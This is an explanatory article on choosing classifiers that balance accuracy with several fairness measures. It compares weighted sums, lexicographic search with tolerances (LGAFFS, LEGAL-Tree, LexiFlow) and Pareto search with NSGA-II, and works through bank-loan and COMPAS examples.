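# Lexicographic and Pareto search for classifiers that are accurate and fair by several measures

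## What is being traded off when a classifier must be accurate and fair in several ways?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and some courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend. Developers long judged classifiers mainly by how often they were right. They now also ask whether a classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike, and researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. Some of these measures conflict with accuracy and some with one another, so a developer usually cannot maximize accuracy and every fairness measure at once.

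Each such score is an objective, so choosing a model by several of them is a multi-objective optimization problem. Lexicographic search ranks the objectives, usually with accuracy first, and returns one model. Pareto search leaves them unranked and returns a set of models that balance them differently. *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm* (Brookhouse and Freitas, 2022) introduced LGAFFS, a lexicographic method. Pareto searches for fair classifiers mostly use NSGA-II, a general-purpose algorithm.

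### Right and wrong decisions, group by group

Binary classification has two classes, positive (1) and negative (0). For a bank, the positive class is the people who will repay. Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. Comparing them gives four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The table of these counts is called the confusion matrix.

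A sensitive feature, S, is an attribute such as sex, race or age that splits people into groups to be compared for fairness. Brookhouse and Freitas use two groups, a protected one (S = 1), whose members are more likely to suffer discrimination, and an unprotected one (S = 0). Deleting the sensitive feature from the data rarely ensures fairness, because other features together tend to reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of browsing histories, in which each visited website correlates only slightly with gender but many together can predict it well.

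Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank with 6,000 mortgage applicants who have been in the housing market for a long time, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, of whom 200 do. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class (here, those who repay on time), which is 0.33 for the experienced applicants and 0.10 for the young ones. Suppose the bank's classifier accepts 80 percent of the people who will repay and 20 percent of those who will not, in both groups.

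| | Experienced applicants (S = 0) | Young applicants (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay, accepted (TP) | 1,600 | 160 |
| Will repay, rejected (FN) | 400 | 40 |
| Will not repay, accepted (FP) | 800 | 360 |
| Will not repay, rejected (TN) | 3,200 | 1,440 |

### One accuracy score and four fairness scores

LGAFFS seeks to maximize the measures below. Their definitions come from *Fair Feature Selection* (Brookhouse and Freitas, 2023), which compares LGAFFS with a Pareto method. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

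The demographic parity score compares how often the classifier accepts people from each group:

Demographic parity score = 1 − | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) |

The 2022 paper uses the same formula under the name "discrimination score", which is confusing because a score of 1 means the groups have equal acceptance rates. The bank accepts 2,400 of 6,000 experienced applicants (40 percent) and 520 of 2,000 young ones (26 percent), so it scores 0.86. The formula does not include the true outcome Y, so a bank that accepted the best-qualified 30 percent of one group and a random 30 percent of the other would score 1.

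Two further scores do use the true outcome. The false-positive balance score compares false positive rates, that is, the share of people in the negative class whom the classifier wrongly accepts. The false-negative balance score compares false negative rates, the share of people in the positive class whom it wrongly rejects:

False-positive balance = 1 − | FP₀ / (FP₀ + TN₀) − FP₁ / (FP₁ + TN₁) |

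False-negative balance = 1 − | FN₀ / (FN₀ + TP₀) − FN₁ / (FN₁ + TP₁) |

The subscripts stand for the groups S = 0 and S = 1. In the bank's case, both groups have a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20 percent, so both balance scores equal 1. When people want to be accepted, as for a loan or an interview, a false negative denies someone an opportunity, and many writers on fairness give that error the most weight.

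Demographic parity and the two balance scores are group fairness measures: they compare averages and are blind to how any one person fares. Consistency is an individual measure, and it belongs in the set because the main experiments on lexicographic and Pareto search use it. For each of N people it finds the k others whose features are most similar and checks whether the classifier gives them the same prediction:

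Consistency = 1 − (1 / Nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ | ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ |

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbors of person i. Brookhouse and Freitas point out that this measure works less well as the number of features grows, because the distances between people also grow and the "nearest" neighbors become less alike.

All four fairness scores share an embarrassing property. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has identical acceptance and error rates in every group and never separates two neighbors, and it scores 1 on each of them. Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is weak protection against this. A bank that turned down all 8,000 applicants would be right about 5,800 of them, or 72.5 percent. Brookhouse and Freitas therefore measure accuracy with the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity:

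Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Geometric mean = √(Sensitivity × Specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier gets right, and specificity is the same for negative cases. A classifier that rejects everyone has a sensitivity of 0, so the geometric mean of the two is also 0. The classifier in the table scores 0.80 on both, so its geometric mean is 0.80. From here on, "accuracy" means this geometric mean when it refers to an objective.

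### Why the scores cannot all reach 1

The bank's classifier has perfect balance scores and still accepts 40 percent of one group and 26 percent of the other. That is arithmetic, and no better training would remove it. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate (the same thing as sensitivity) and FPR the false positive rate. Then

Acceptance rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR = FPR + p · (TPR − FPR)

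If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their acceptance rates differ by (p₀ − p₁) · (TPR − FPR). For the bank this is 0.233 × 0.6, or 0.14, the gap between 40 and 26 percent. The gap closes only if the base rates p₀ and p₁ are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier accepts people who will repay and people who won't at the same rate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove the general statement for any score and a binary outcome.

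Bargh and colleagues give figures for a useless classifier that accepts 30 percent of everybody. Among experienced applicants, it accepts 600 of the 2,000 who will repay and 1,200 of the 4,000 who will not, and it accepts the same proportions of young applicants. Demographic parity and both balance scores are 1. The geometric mean is √(0.3 × 0.7), about 0.46, and no classifier of this kind can get above 0.5. When base rates differ, a classifier can score perfectly on all three fairness measures only if it has no predictive value.

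The best-known impossibility results concern a neighboring conflict, which came to light through COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as comparable white defendants. (The "positive" class is the unwelcome one here, which often causes confusion.) Northpointe, the developer, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity: among defendants with a high-risk rating, the same share of each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be correct. Write PPV, the positive predictive value, for the share of positive predictions that turn out true, and FNR for the false negative rate. Within any group,

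FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analyzed, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so any classifier with equal positive predictive values for the two groups had to have unequal error rates.

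The bank's error rates are equal for the two groups, but its PPV is not. Of the 2,400 experienced applicants it accepts, 1,600 will repay (67 percent), compared with 160 of the 520 young applicants it accepts (31 percent). To raise the young group's PPV to 67 percent while still accepting 160 of its good payers, the bank would have to cut that group's false acceptances from 360 to 80. The false positive rate would then be 4.4 percent for young applicants and 20 percent for experienced ones.

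*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions on scores that express a probability. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, about 70 percent belong to the positive class. Balance for the positive class means that people who truly belong to it get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class is the equivalent for everyone else. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A second theorem shows that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the base rates are nearly equal.

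Neither theorem applies directly to the four fairness scores above, because none of those scores involves predictive value or calibration. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. The conflict that matters for a search over these objectives is between demographic parity and the two balance scores. None of these proofs covers consistency, but it can suffer indirectly, because lowering the threshold for one group to even out acceptance rates may lead to different decisions for two nearly identical applicants from different groups.

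In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) give one short proof of the pairwise conflicts between fairness criteria. They also warn that whenever two groups' data differ in distribution, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria of this type and still violate another. They trace the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests found that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

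Exact fairness is demanding, however, and most of the practical interest is in partial fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* derives a smooth trade-off between partial fairness and predictive signal, in which more signal is lost as the gap in base rates grows. The first gains in fairness can require only a small loss of accuracy. On a German credit dataset, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that giving up about 2 percent of accuracy improved equality of acceptance by nearly 50 percent, or consistency by 33 percent. This is one small benchmark, with 1,000 records in its standard form, so the trade-off may differ on other data.

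Philosophers disagree about how to respond when fairness criteria conflict. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) notes that some hold that only one criterion matters morally, while others would choose case by case, relax the criteria, or drop them for a different approach. Champion argues that nearly all of these answers leave a multi-objective problem, since even a single fairness criterion usually lowers accuracy. A criterion that protects one group can also hide harm to subgroups within it.

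### What the search runs over

To trade off objectives, a search must compare many candidate models. LGAFFS generates them by feature selection, running the same learning algorithm on different subsets of the dataset's columns. Omitting a feature that is a proxy for race or age can change the fairness scores substantially, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. A dataset with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets of features, which is just over a million for 20 features and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the 128 features of the Communities data in Brookhouse and Freitas's experiments. Other searches vary a model's settings, or hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. In *GESD* (2026), a system that runs NSGA-II on measures of fairness, explainability and predictive performance, each candidate is a model configuration.

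Nobody can try 10³⁸ subsets, and improving one subset step by step tends to get stuck, because features interact and a column that looks worthless alone may matter next to another. A genetic algorithm is a common way around this. It keeps a whole population of candidates, each in the form of a string of bits. With six features, 101100 means "use the first, third and fourth". The algorithm scores every candidate by training a classifier on the features that its string switches on and testing that classifier on training records held back for the purpose. Then it builds the next generation:

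1. It draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one as a parent, a step known as tournament selection, and does the same again for a second parent.
2. It recombines the parents. In uniform crossover each position in a child comes from either parent at random, so 101100 and 011001 might yield 111000 and 001101.
3. It mutates the children by flipping an occasional bit, so that 111000 might become 111010.
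4. It repeats these steps until the new population is full. Many versions also copy the best candidate or candidates across unchanged, which is elitism.

After some number of generations the algorithm stops and reports what it has found. Nearly all of this procedure is the same however many objectives there are, except for what "better" and "best" mean. Their meaning is obvious with one objective, but with four or five somebody has to define them, and lexicographic and Pareto search define them differently.

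### Dominance and the Pareto front

Model A dominates model B if A is at least as good as B on every objective and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't require deciding which objective matters more. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. Five invented models illustrate this with four objectives, listed in the order accuracy, demographic parity, false-positive balance and false-negative balance.

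| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity | False-positive balance | False-negative balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.800 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| M2 | 0.792 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.795 |
| M3 | 0.784 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.830 |
| M4 | 0.700 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| M5 | 0.791 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.780 |

M2 beats M5 on all four objectives and so dominates it. M1, M2, M3 and M4 make up the Pareto front because none of them is dominated. For example, M1 is more accurate than M2 and slightly better on false-negative balance, but M2 is better on the other two objectives. M4 is far ahead on fairness but ten points behind M1 on accuracy.

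Dominance does not depend on the size of a difference. If M5's accuracy were 0.793 instead of 0.791, M2 would no longer dominate it, and M5 would join the front because of a lead of 0.001.

A front also depends on which models are compared. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derive the true front for yes-or-no decisions, over every possible decision rule. For a broad class of group fairness measures, this front consists of rules that apply a separate cutoff to each group's estimated probability of success. A search limited to one family of models finds only that family's front, which may fall short of the true one. This limit applies to any search over feature subsets with a fixed learning algorithm, however it compares candidates.

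### Adding the scores up

The oldest way to define "better" for several objectives is to merge them into a single number. The weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight that expresses its importance and adds the results:

Q = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Any ordinary search can then maximize Q. Freitas, in *A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining*, objects that the weights are usually guesses that users must make before seeing any results. He also argues that adding a salary to a number of children is meaningless, even after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and that the same is true of adding a model's accuracy to its simplicity. Fairness scores are already proportions, so they need no rescaling, but it remains unclear what the sum of accuracy and demographic parity would measure.

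His most telling objection is an example about hiring. Three candidates for a data-mining job take tests in machine learning and statistics. The first scores 9.5 and 5, the second 7 and 7, and the third 5 and 9.5. Many employers would want the second candidate, the only one with a good grasp of both subjects, but no weighted sum of the scores will select that person. If machine learning has weight w and statistics 1 − w, the totals are 5 + 4.5w for the first candidate, 7 for the second and 9.5 − 4.5w for the third. At equal weights the first and third candidates tie at 7.25, and any other weights give one of them a higher total. Multiplying the two scores does favor the second candidate, by 49 to 47.5, but an employer would think of that formula only after deciding whom to hire.

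Any weighted sum of the measures can select only models where the Pareto front bulges outward. It misses models where the front dents inward, and changing the weights does not help.

M2 is in such a dent. Averaging M1 and M3 objective by objective gives 0.792, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.815, which equals M2 on the first three objectives and beats it on the fourth. Whatever the weights, M1 or M3 therefore has a total at least as high as M2's, so M2 can never have the highest total on its own, although no model in the table dominates it. Which of the other models has the highest total depends heavily on weights that few people could defend. With a weight of 1 on each fairness score, it is M4 if the weight on accuracy is below about 4.6, M3 if it is between 4.6 and 14.4, and M1 if it is higher.

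Weighted sums are still the dominant approach to fairness in deep learning. Evolutionary methods can reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss, but they scale poorly to large neural networks, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Developers mostly train such networks by following the gradient of one combined score.

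## How does lexicographic search put accuracy first?

In lexicographic search, the user ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. The search compares two models on the first objective and uses the second only if they tie on the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by first letter, then by second letter among words that start alike.

### Strict order

Let f₁, f₂, …, fₘ be the objectives in order of priority. In the strict version, model A beats model B if there is some k for which

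fₖ(A) > fₖ(B), while fᵢ(A) = fᵢ(B) for every i < k

*ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for multi-objective problems, gives an equivalent definition as a chain of constrained problems:

v₁ = max f₁(x)

v₂ = max f₂(x), subject to f₁(x) = v₁

v₃ = max f₃(x), subject to f₁(x) = v₁ and f₂(x) = v₂

The chain continues to the last objective. Each problem is limited to the models that solved all the problems before it, so no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as "a priori" because the user must state preferences before the search begins.

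The strict order picks a winner between any two models with different scores, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But two different models seldom have exactly the same accuracy, so accuracy alone determines nearly every comparison, and fairness rarely affects the result. Among the five example models M1 to M5, M1 wins because it has the highest accuracy, 0.800, regardless of the fairness scores. The strict order is useful for objectives that take whole-number values, such as the depth of a decision tree, because they tie often enough for later objectives to matter.

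*The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications* (Freitas, 2024) gives two more reasons why real-valued objectives need a looser test than exact equality. A difference very close to zero rarely matters in practice, and computers store real numbers with limited precision, which makes exact equality unreliable.

Small errors can also have large effects. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.8000 and 0.7999 and demographic parity scores of 0.50 and 0.95. An error of a few ten-thousandths in measuring accuracy can switch the choice between them. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) gives a similar general result for a related order that compares solutions by their smallest component first. An algorithm that solves each step only approximately can end up far from the true lexicographic maximum, however small the approximation error.

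### Counting near-equal scores as ties

Lexicographic search usually uses a tolerance threshold, ε. Two models tie on an objective if their scores differ by ε or less, and the search then compares them on the next objective. If they tie on every objective, the search picks the model with the better score on the first one, however small the difference.

Freitas illustrates this with accuracy first, fairness second and ε = 0.01. Classifier C1 has an accuracy of 0.70 and a fairness of 0.80, and C2 has 0.90 and 0.60. C2 wins because it is more accurate, and its lower fairness doesn't matter. A third classifier, C3, has 0.69 and 0.85. C1 and C3 tie on accuracy because they differ by no more than ε, so C3 wins on fairness, and the user gives up one point of accuracy for five points of fairness.

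That example lies exactly on the boundary, so rounding error changes the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.70 − 0.69 is 0.010000000000000009, so a program that applied the rule literally would find no tie and choose C1. With the tolerance, the switch between objectives is still abrupt, but it happens at a difference of ε instead of zero.

### AQ18 and LEGAL-Tree

Machine learning has used ranked criteria with tolerances since at least 1999, when Kenneth Kaufman and Ryszard Michalski described AQ18, a program that learns classification rules. AQ18 scored candidate rules on an ordered list of criteria, each with its own tolerance. It kept the rules that came within the tolerance of the best score on the first criterion, applied the second criterion to those, and continued down the list.

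Basgalupp, Barros and colleagues (2009), in *LEGAL-Tree*, applied lexicographic search to genetic algorithms that build decision trees, with each candidate a whole tree. The search compares accuracy on a validation set first and tree size second, with tolerances of one percentage point and two nodes. To explain why they did not use Pareto dominance, they compare a tree with 90 percent accuracy and 20 nodes to one with 70 percent accuracy and 15 nodes. Neither dominates the other, though most users would clearly prefer the more accurate one.

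The first version by Basgalupp and colleagues fitted the validation set too closely. On one of seven datasets it was significantly less accurate than J48, a standard decision-tree learner. For the second version they added accuracy on the data used to build the trees as a middle objective, and they widened the accuracy tolerances to two points. This version's accuracy did not differ significantly from J48's on any dataset. Its trees were significantly smaller on three datasets and significantly larger on one. On a German credit dataset, its trees averaged 16 nodes and 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 117 nodes and 70.5 percent for J48. Basgalupp and colleagues made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

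### LGAFFS from start to finish

Brookhouse and Freitas used ranked comparison in LGAFFS, with accuracy first and four fairness measures tied for second. The measures are tied because researchers have not agreed on how to order them, so LGAFFS combines them through a vote over all 24 possible orders. Brookhouse and Freitas rejected Pareto dominance because it would keep a model like M4, the fairest of the five examples, no matter how inaccurate it was, and the search would waste effort on similar models.

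The first population has 100 feature subsets, and LGAFFS varies their sizes deliberately. Candidate number i switches on each feature with probability

p = 0.1 + 0.004 × i

so the probability climbs from about 10 percent for the first candidate to 50 percent for the last. Brookhouse and Freitas call this ramped initialization. With a single probability for everyone, the candidates would all be of similar size. For the 128 features of the Communities data and p = 0.3, about 95 percent of them would have between 28 and 49 features. The ramp produces candidates with anything from about 13 features to about 64.

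LGAFFS then scores every candidate by internal cross-validation. It splits the training data into three parts, trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on two of them, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. With 100 candidates, 50 generations and three forests per candidate, one run trains up to 15,000 forests. Brookhouse and Freitas ran the whole procedure inside ten-fold cross-validation for all but one dataset, which multiplies the work by ten.

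In each two-way tournament, the more accurate candidate becomes the parent if the accuracies differ by more than ε = 0.01. Otherwise, the winner of the fairness vote becomes the parent if it leads by more than one of the 24 votes. If neither candidate does, the more accurate one becomes the parent. Pairs of parents undergo uniform crossover with probability 0.9, and the mutation rate is 0.05. Brookhouse and Freitas did not tune any of these settings.

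LGAFFS uses a different rule for elitism, which copies one candidate unchanged into the next generation. It finds the most accurate candidate in the population and shortlists every candidate within ε of its accuracy. It then ranks the shortlist by fairness under each of the 24 orders and averages the ranks. If the candidate with the best average rank is more than one place ahead of the most accurate candidate, LGAFFS copies it. Otherwise, it copies the most accurate candidate. The published pseudocode subtracts the two ranks the wrong way round, but the accompanying text makes the rule clear. On a shortlist of two, the average ranks can differ by at most one place, so LGAFFS always copies the more accurate candidate.

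### Pairwise comparison can go in circles

The tournament and the elitism step both use ε = 0.01, but the tournament compares two candidates with each other, while elitism compares each candidate with the most accurate one. The example models M1, M2 and M3 have accuracies of 0.800, 0.792 and 0.784, so M3 is within ε of M2 but not of M1, the most accurate of the three.

M1 and M2 differ by 0.008 in accuracy, which counts as a tie. M2 is clearly better on demographic parity and false-positive balance and ties on false-negative balance, so M2 beats M1. M2 and M3 also differ by 0.008 in accuracy, and M3 is better on all three fairness scores, so M3 beats M2. But M1 and M3 differ by 0.016, so M1 beats M3 on accuracy. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no best model.

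Amos Tversky described this pattern in human choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used the term "lexicographic semiorder" for a ranked comparison that ignores small differences on the first criterion. In one experiment, people chose between pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. When the two gambles were neighbors in the series, some participants ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. When the same participants chose between the first and last gambles, the difference in odds was too big to ignore, and they took the better odds.

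A genetic algorithm can still run tournaments when such cycles occur, because a tournament needs only a winner for each pair. Selection then favors none of the three models over the others. The cycle is a problem when a program uses the pairwise rule to find a single best model, because the result can depend on the order of comparison. A program that goes through a list and keeps the current winner ends with M3 if the order is M1, M2, M3, but with M1 if the order is M2, M3, M1. LEGAL-Tree applies the pairwise rule to its trees and also copies the best 5 percent of them into the next generation, which requires a ranking that the rule does not always provide.

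Comparing each model with the best one avoids this. The highest accuracy among the five example models is 0.800, so the cutoff is 0.790, and M1, M2 and M5 make the shortlist. M3's accuracy is 0.006 too low. M2 is the fairest of the three under every order of the fairness measures, with an average rank of 1 against 2.5 for M1, so LGAFFS's elitism picks M2. No weighted sum could have singled M2 out. Cycles cannot occur because the rule amounts to lowering every accuracy above 0.790 to 0.790 and then comparing strictly, which never produces a cycle.

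This rule has its own weakness, because the choice between two models can depend on a third. For example, adding a sixth model that nobody would want to use, with an accuracy of 0.803 but terrible fairness scores, raises the cutoff to 0.793. M2 then drops off the shortlist, and the choice changes to M1, the fairest model left.

### Accuracy can slip a little in every generation

LGAFFS's elitism compares each candidate's accuracy with the best in the current population and keeps no record of the best in earlier generations. Suppose M1 is the most accurate candidate in one generation, but elitism copies M2 forward because it is fairer. M1 may not survive. With 20 features, and if the mutation rate applies to each bit separately, a child has only about a 4 percent chance of avoiding both crossover and mutation. If M1 disappears and nothing as accurate replaces it, the highest accuracy in the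 next generation is M2's 0.792, and the cutoff falls to 0.782, which lets M3 onto the shortlist. If one or two other candidates fall between M2 and M3 in fairness, M3 becomes the new elite, even though its accuracy is 0.016 below M1's and the tolerance is 0.01.

Each generation can repeat this step, so over g generations the loss can approach g × ε, which is half the accuracy scale for 50 generations and ε = 0.01. So large a loss is very unlikely, because tournaments keep favoring accurate candidates and a population of 100 will usually contain some. A loss of a few times ε is more plausible. On the Adult Income data with age as the sensitive feature, LGAFFS ended with an accuracy of 0.648, against 0.760 for a forest that used every feature. Drift may be part of the reason, but the search may also have failed to find a small subset that matched the full set, or cross-validation accuracy may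 have been a poor guide to test accuracy.

To fix this, the program can store the highest accuracy found so far and measure the tolerance from that. In the example, the cutoff would stay at 0.790 and M3 would never qualify. However, the stored accuracy would tend to be somewhat too high, because the best of several thousand scores on the same validation data is partly luck. A cutoff that is too high excludes models that should qualify.

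### LexiFlow

LexiFlow measures tolerances from the best results found so far in the search. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) designed it for choosing hyperparameters, and in *Targeted Hyperparameter Optimization with Lexicographic Preferences Over Multiple Objectives* they report strong results on several tuning tasks.

LexiFlow has no population. It keeps one current configuration, a point in the space of possible settings, and moves it step by step:

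1. It picks a random direction and tries a new configuration one step away in that direction.
2. If the new configuration is better, LexiFlow moves there. If not, it tries one step in the opposite direction, and if that fails too, it stays where it is.
3. After 2^(d−1) failed rounds, where d is the number of hyperparameters, it shortens the step.
4. When the step becomes very short, LexiFlow restarts from a random point near the original one, with a longer step than before.

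"Better" has a lexicographic meaning here. LexiFlow minimizes losses, so low numbers are good, and each objective has a cutoff:

zᵢ = (1 + κᵢ) × (lowest loss on objective i so far)

The tolerance κᵢ is a proportion, and the search takes the lowest loss only over configurations that met the cutoffs for all higher-priority objectives. Two configurations tie on an objective if both meet its cutoff or if their losses are equal. If they tie on every objective, the strict order breaks the tie. At any moment the cutoffs are the same for every pair, so the comparison cannot cycle. When the search finds a lower loss on the first objective, that objective's cutoff tightens, and a configuration that met the old cutoff may not meet the new one.

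The proportional tolerance comes from a modified version of LexiFlow. The original used absolute tolerances and accepted an optional target for each objective, beyond which improvement no longer counts. Microsoft includes this kind of search in FLAML, its open-source library for automated machine learning. Users list metrics in order of priority, for example error rate and then prediction time, and can add targets and absolute or percentage tolerances.

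Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the modified version in *HyperTime* to find models that keep working as data change over time. They split the validation data by period. The first objective is average loss across the periods, and the second is loss in the worst period. On all six datasets of Wild-Time, a benchmark for changes over time, HyperTime had better average and worst-period scores than standard training. On a set of yearbook photographs, its average score was 84.6, compared with 77.7 for standard training, and its worst-period score was 73.9, compared with 65.2. On four of the other datasets, the average improved by only one or two points.

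Comparing HyperTime with CFO, a similar tuning method that considers only average loss, is a stricter test of the ranking. With validation periods in chronological order, HyperTime reduced the average test loss on an electricity dataset from 0.1689 to 0.1653, but its worst-period loss was slightly higher (0.2112 against 0.2106). In predicting ships' power use, it reduced both the average error and the worst-period error, the latter by about 16 percent. HyperTime also beat four weighted sums that gave the worst period between 5 and 20 percent of the weight. These experiments support the ranked search as a tuning method, but none involves a fairness measure.

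*Refined Coreset Selection* (2023) adapts LexiFlow to finding a small part of a training set that can stand in for the whole. Each candidate is a mask that marks which training examples to keep, much as LGAFFS's bit strings do for features. In each round, the search compares the current mask with two nearby ones.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) applies the ranked approach to counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for a classifier to reach another decision. It cites LexiFlow as a precedent and uses a tolerance of 0.01 on normalized objectives. It also acknowledges that the method is limited because users may have no natural order in mind for some sets of objectives, or only a partial one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) uses a strict order to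 train models on several kinds of sensor data, minimizing the second loss only among the parameter settings that minimize the first.

Other recent papers study bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that pick. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies bandits whose results have several components, ranked by importance. The algorithm in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) filters the options one objective at a time. It has a guaranteed limit on regret, the total reward lost by not always picking the best option. In the most favorable case, this limit grows with the square root of the number of objectives, whereas for a method that merges the objectives into one score it grows linearly.

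### How large should the tolerance be?

Many users fix the tolerance in advance. According to Freitas, typical values are 1 to 5 percent of an objective's range, and the same value often works for all objectives once they share a scale. He concedes that the tolerance affects how much an objective counts. A smaller tolerance produces fewer ties, so the objective decides more comparisons, and an infinite one would remove the objective. But he argues that the order of priority matters far more than the tolerance at the usual small values, and that users find it easier to justify an order than a set of weights.

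The same threshold can still mean different things for different objectives and datasets. LGAFFS uses 0.01 for accuracy and for every fairness measure. The smallest dataset in its tests, on students' results in mathematics, has 396 records. Splitting these by two groups and two outcomes gives four cells, at least one of which must contain 99 records or fewer. Changing the prediction for one student in that cell changes the group's error rate by more than 0.01, so LGAFFS would count it as a real difference in fairness.

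Statistics offers a way to adapt the tolerance to the data. Leo Breiman and colleagues did this in 1984 for CART, their decision-tree method, with the one-standard-error rule: choose the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. For an accuracy a measured on n records, the standard error is roughly

√(a × (1 − a) / n)

At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.013 for the 900 training records in each round of the German credit tests and about 0.002 for the 27,000 in the credit card default tests. A fixed ε of 0.01 is therefore smaller than the standard error in the first dataset and about four times as large in the second. The formula overstates the uncertainty when two models are tested on the same records, since they tend to make many of the same mistakes, and a paired test on those records is more exact. Testing models two at a time can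 still produce cycles, because M1 may not differ significantly from M2, nor M2 from M3, while M1 and M3 do differ.

HyperTime's theoretical bound on future loss holds only if the tolerance is wide enough to admit the configuration that does best in the past period most similar to the future. This helps explain what the tolerance is for, but it doesn't determine the tolerance's value, because nobody knows in advance which period that is.

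Fernandes and Medeiros (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Objective Machine Learning with an Optimized Lexicographic Approach*, tried to automate the choice of tolerance. On each of four image datasets, they trained a small neural network from scratch at each of 30 or more tolerances, with prediction loss as the first objective and the size of the network's weights as the second. They then rescaled the two objectives, averaged them for each network, and chose the tolerance with the lowest average.

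The chosen tolerances differed widely: 23.5 for handwritten digits, 5.0 for pictures of clothing, 14.1 for chest X-rays and 0.78 for breast scans. These are multiples of the loss, so they are far larger than Freitas's 1 to 5 percent. For the digits, the loss was about 0.095, and a tolerance of 23.5 lets it rise by about 2.2, to roughly the loss of a network that guesses at random among ten digits. The selected network was still 97 percent accurate, but at tolerances above 24 accuracy fell to 9 percent. On three of the four datasets the results also varied irregularly with the tolerance, so the chosen value may be partly due to chance. Averaging the two rescaled objectives also gives them equal weight, which brings back the weighted sum that ranking the objectives was supposed to replace.

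## How does NSGA-II search for the whole range of trade-offs?

Pareto search looks for models spread along the Pareto front and leaves the user to choose one at the end. It needs neither a ranking of the objectives nor a tolerance. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. The original NSGA, from the 1990s, sorted its candidates slowly, could lose good ones between generations, and made users set a "sharing parameter", the distance below which two candidates counted as crowded. NSGA-II removed all three problems.

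### One generation

NSGA-II uses dominance to move toward the true Pareto front, and a measure of isolation, the crowding distance, to spread its candidates along that front. With a population of N, each generation goes as follows:

1. The algorithm makes N children from the N parents by tournament selection, crossover and mutation.
2. It merges parents and children into one pool of 2N candidates.
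3. It sorts the pool into fronts. The first front holds the candidates that nothing in the pool dominates. The second holds those that nothing dominates once the first front is set aside, and so on.
4. It fills the next population front by front until it reaches a front that is too big for the places left.
5. From that front, it takes the candidates with the largest crowding distances.

Tournaments use the same rule, so the candidate from the better front wins, and if both come from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins. This is a strict lexicographic order, with the front number first. It works without a tolerance because front numbers are whole numbers and often tie. Within a generation, it also can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each candidate's front number and crowding distance are fixed.

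Merging parents and children protects good models better than LGAFFS's elitism does. LGAFFS copies one candidate forward, and the best accuracy in its population can fall from one generation to the next. In NSGA-II, some model in the first front always has the highest accuracy in the pool, and crowding distance gives that model priority for a place in the next generation. As long as the population has room for the best and worst model on each objective (at most ten models for five objectives), its highest accuracy never falls.

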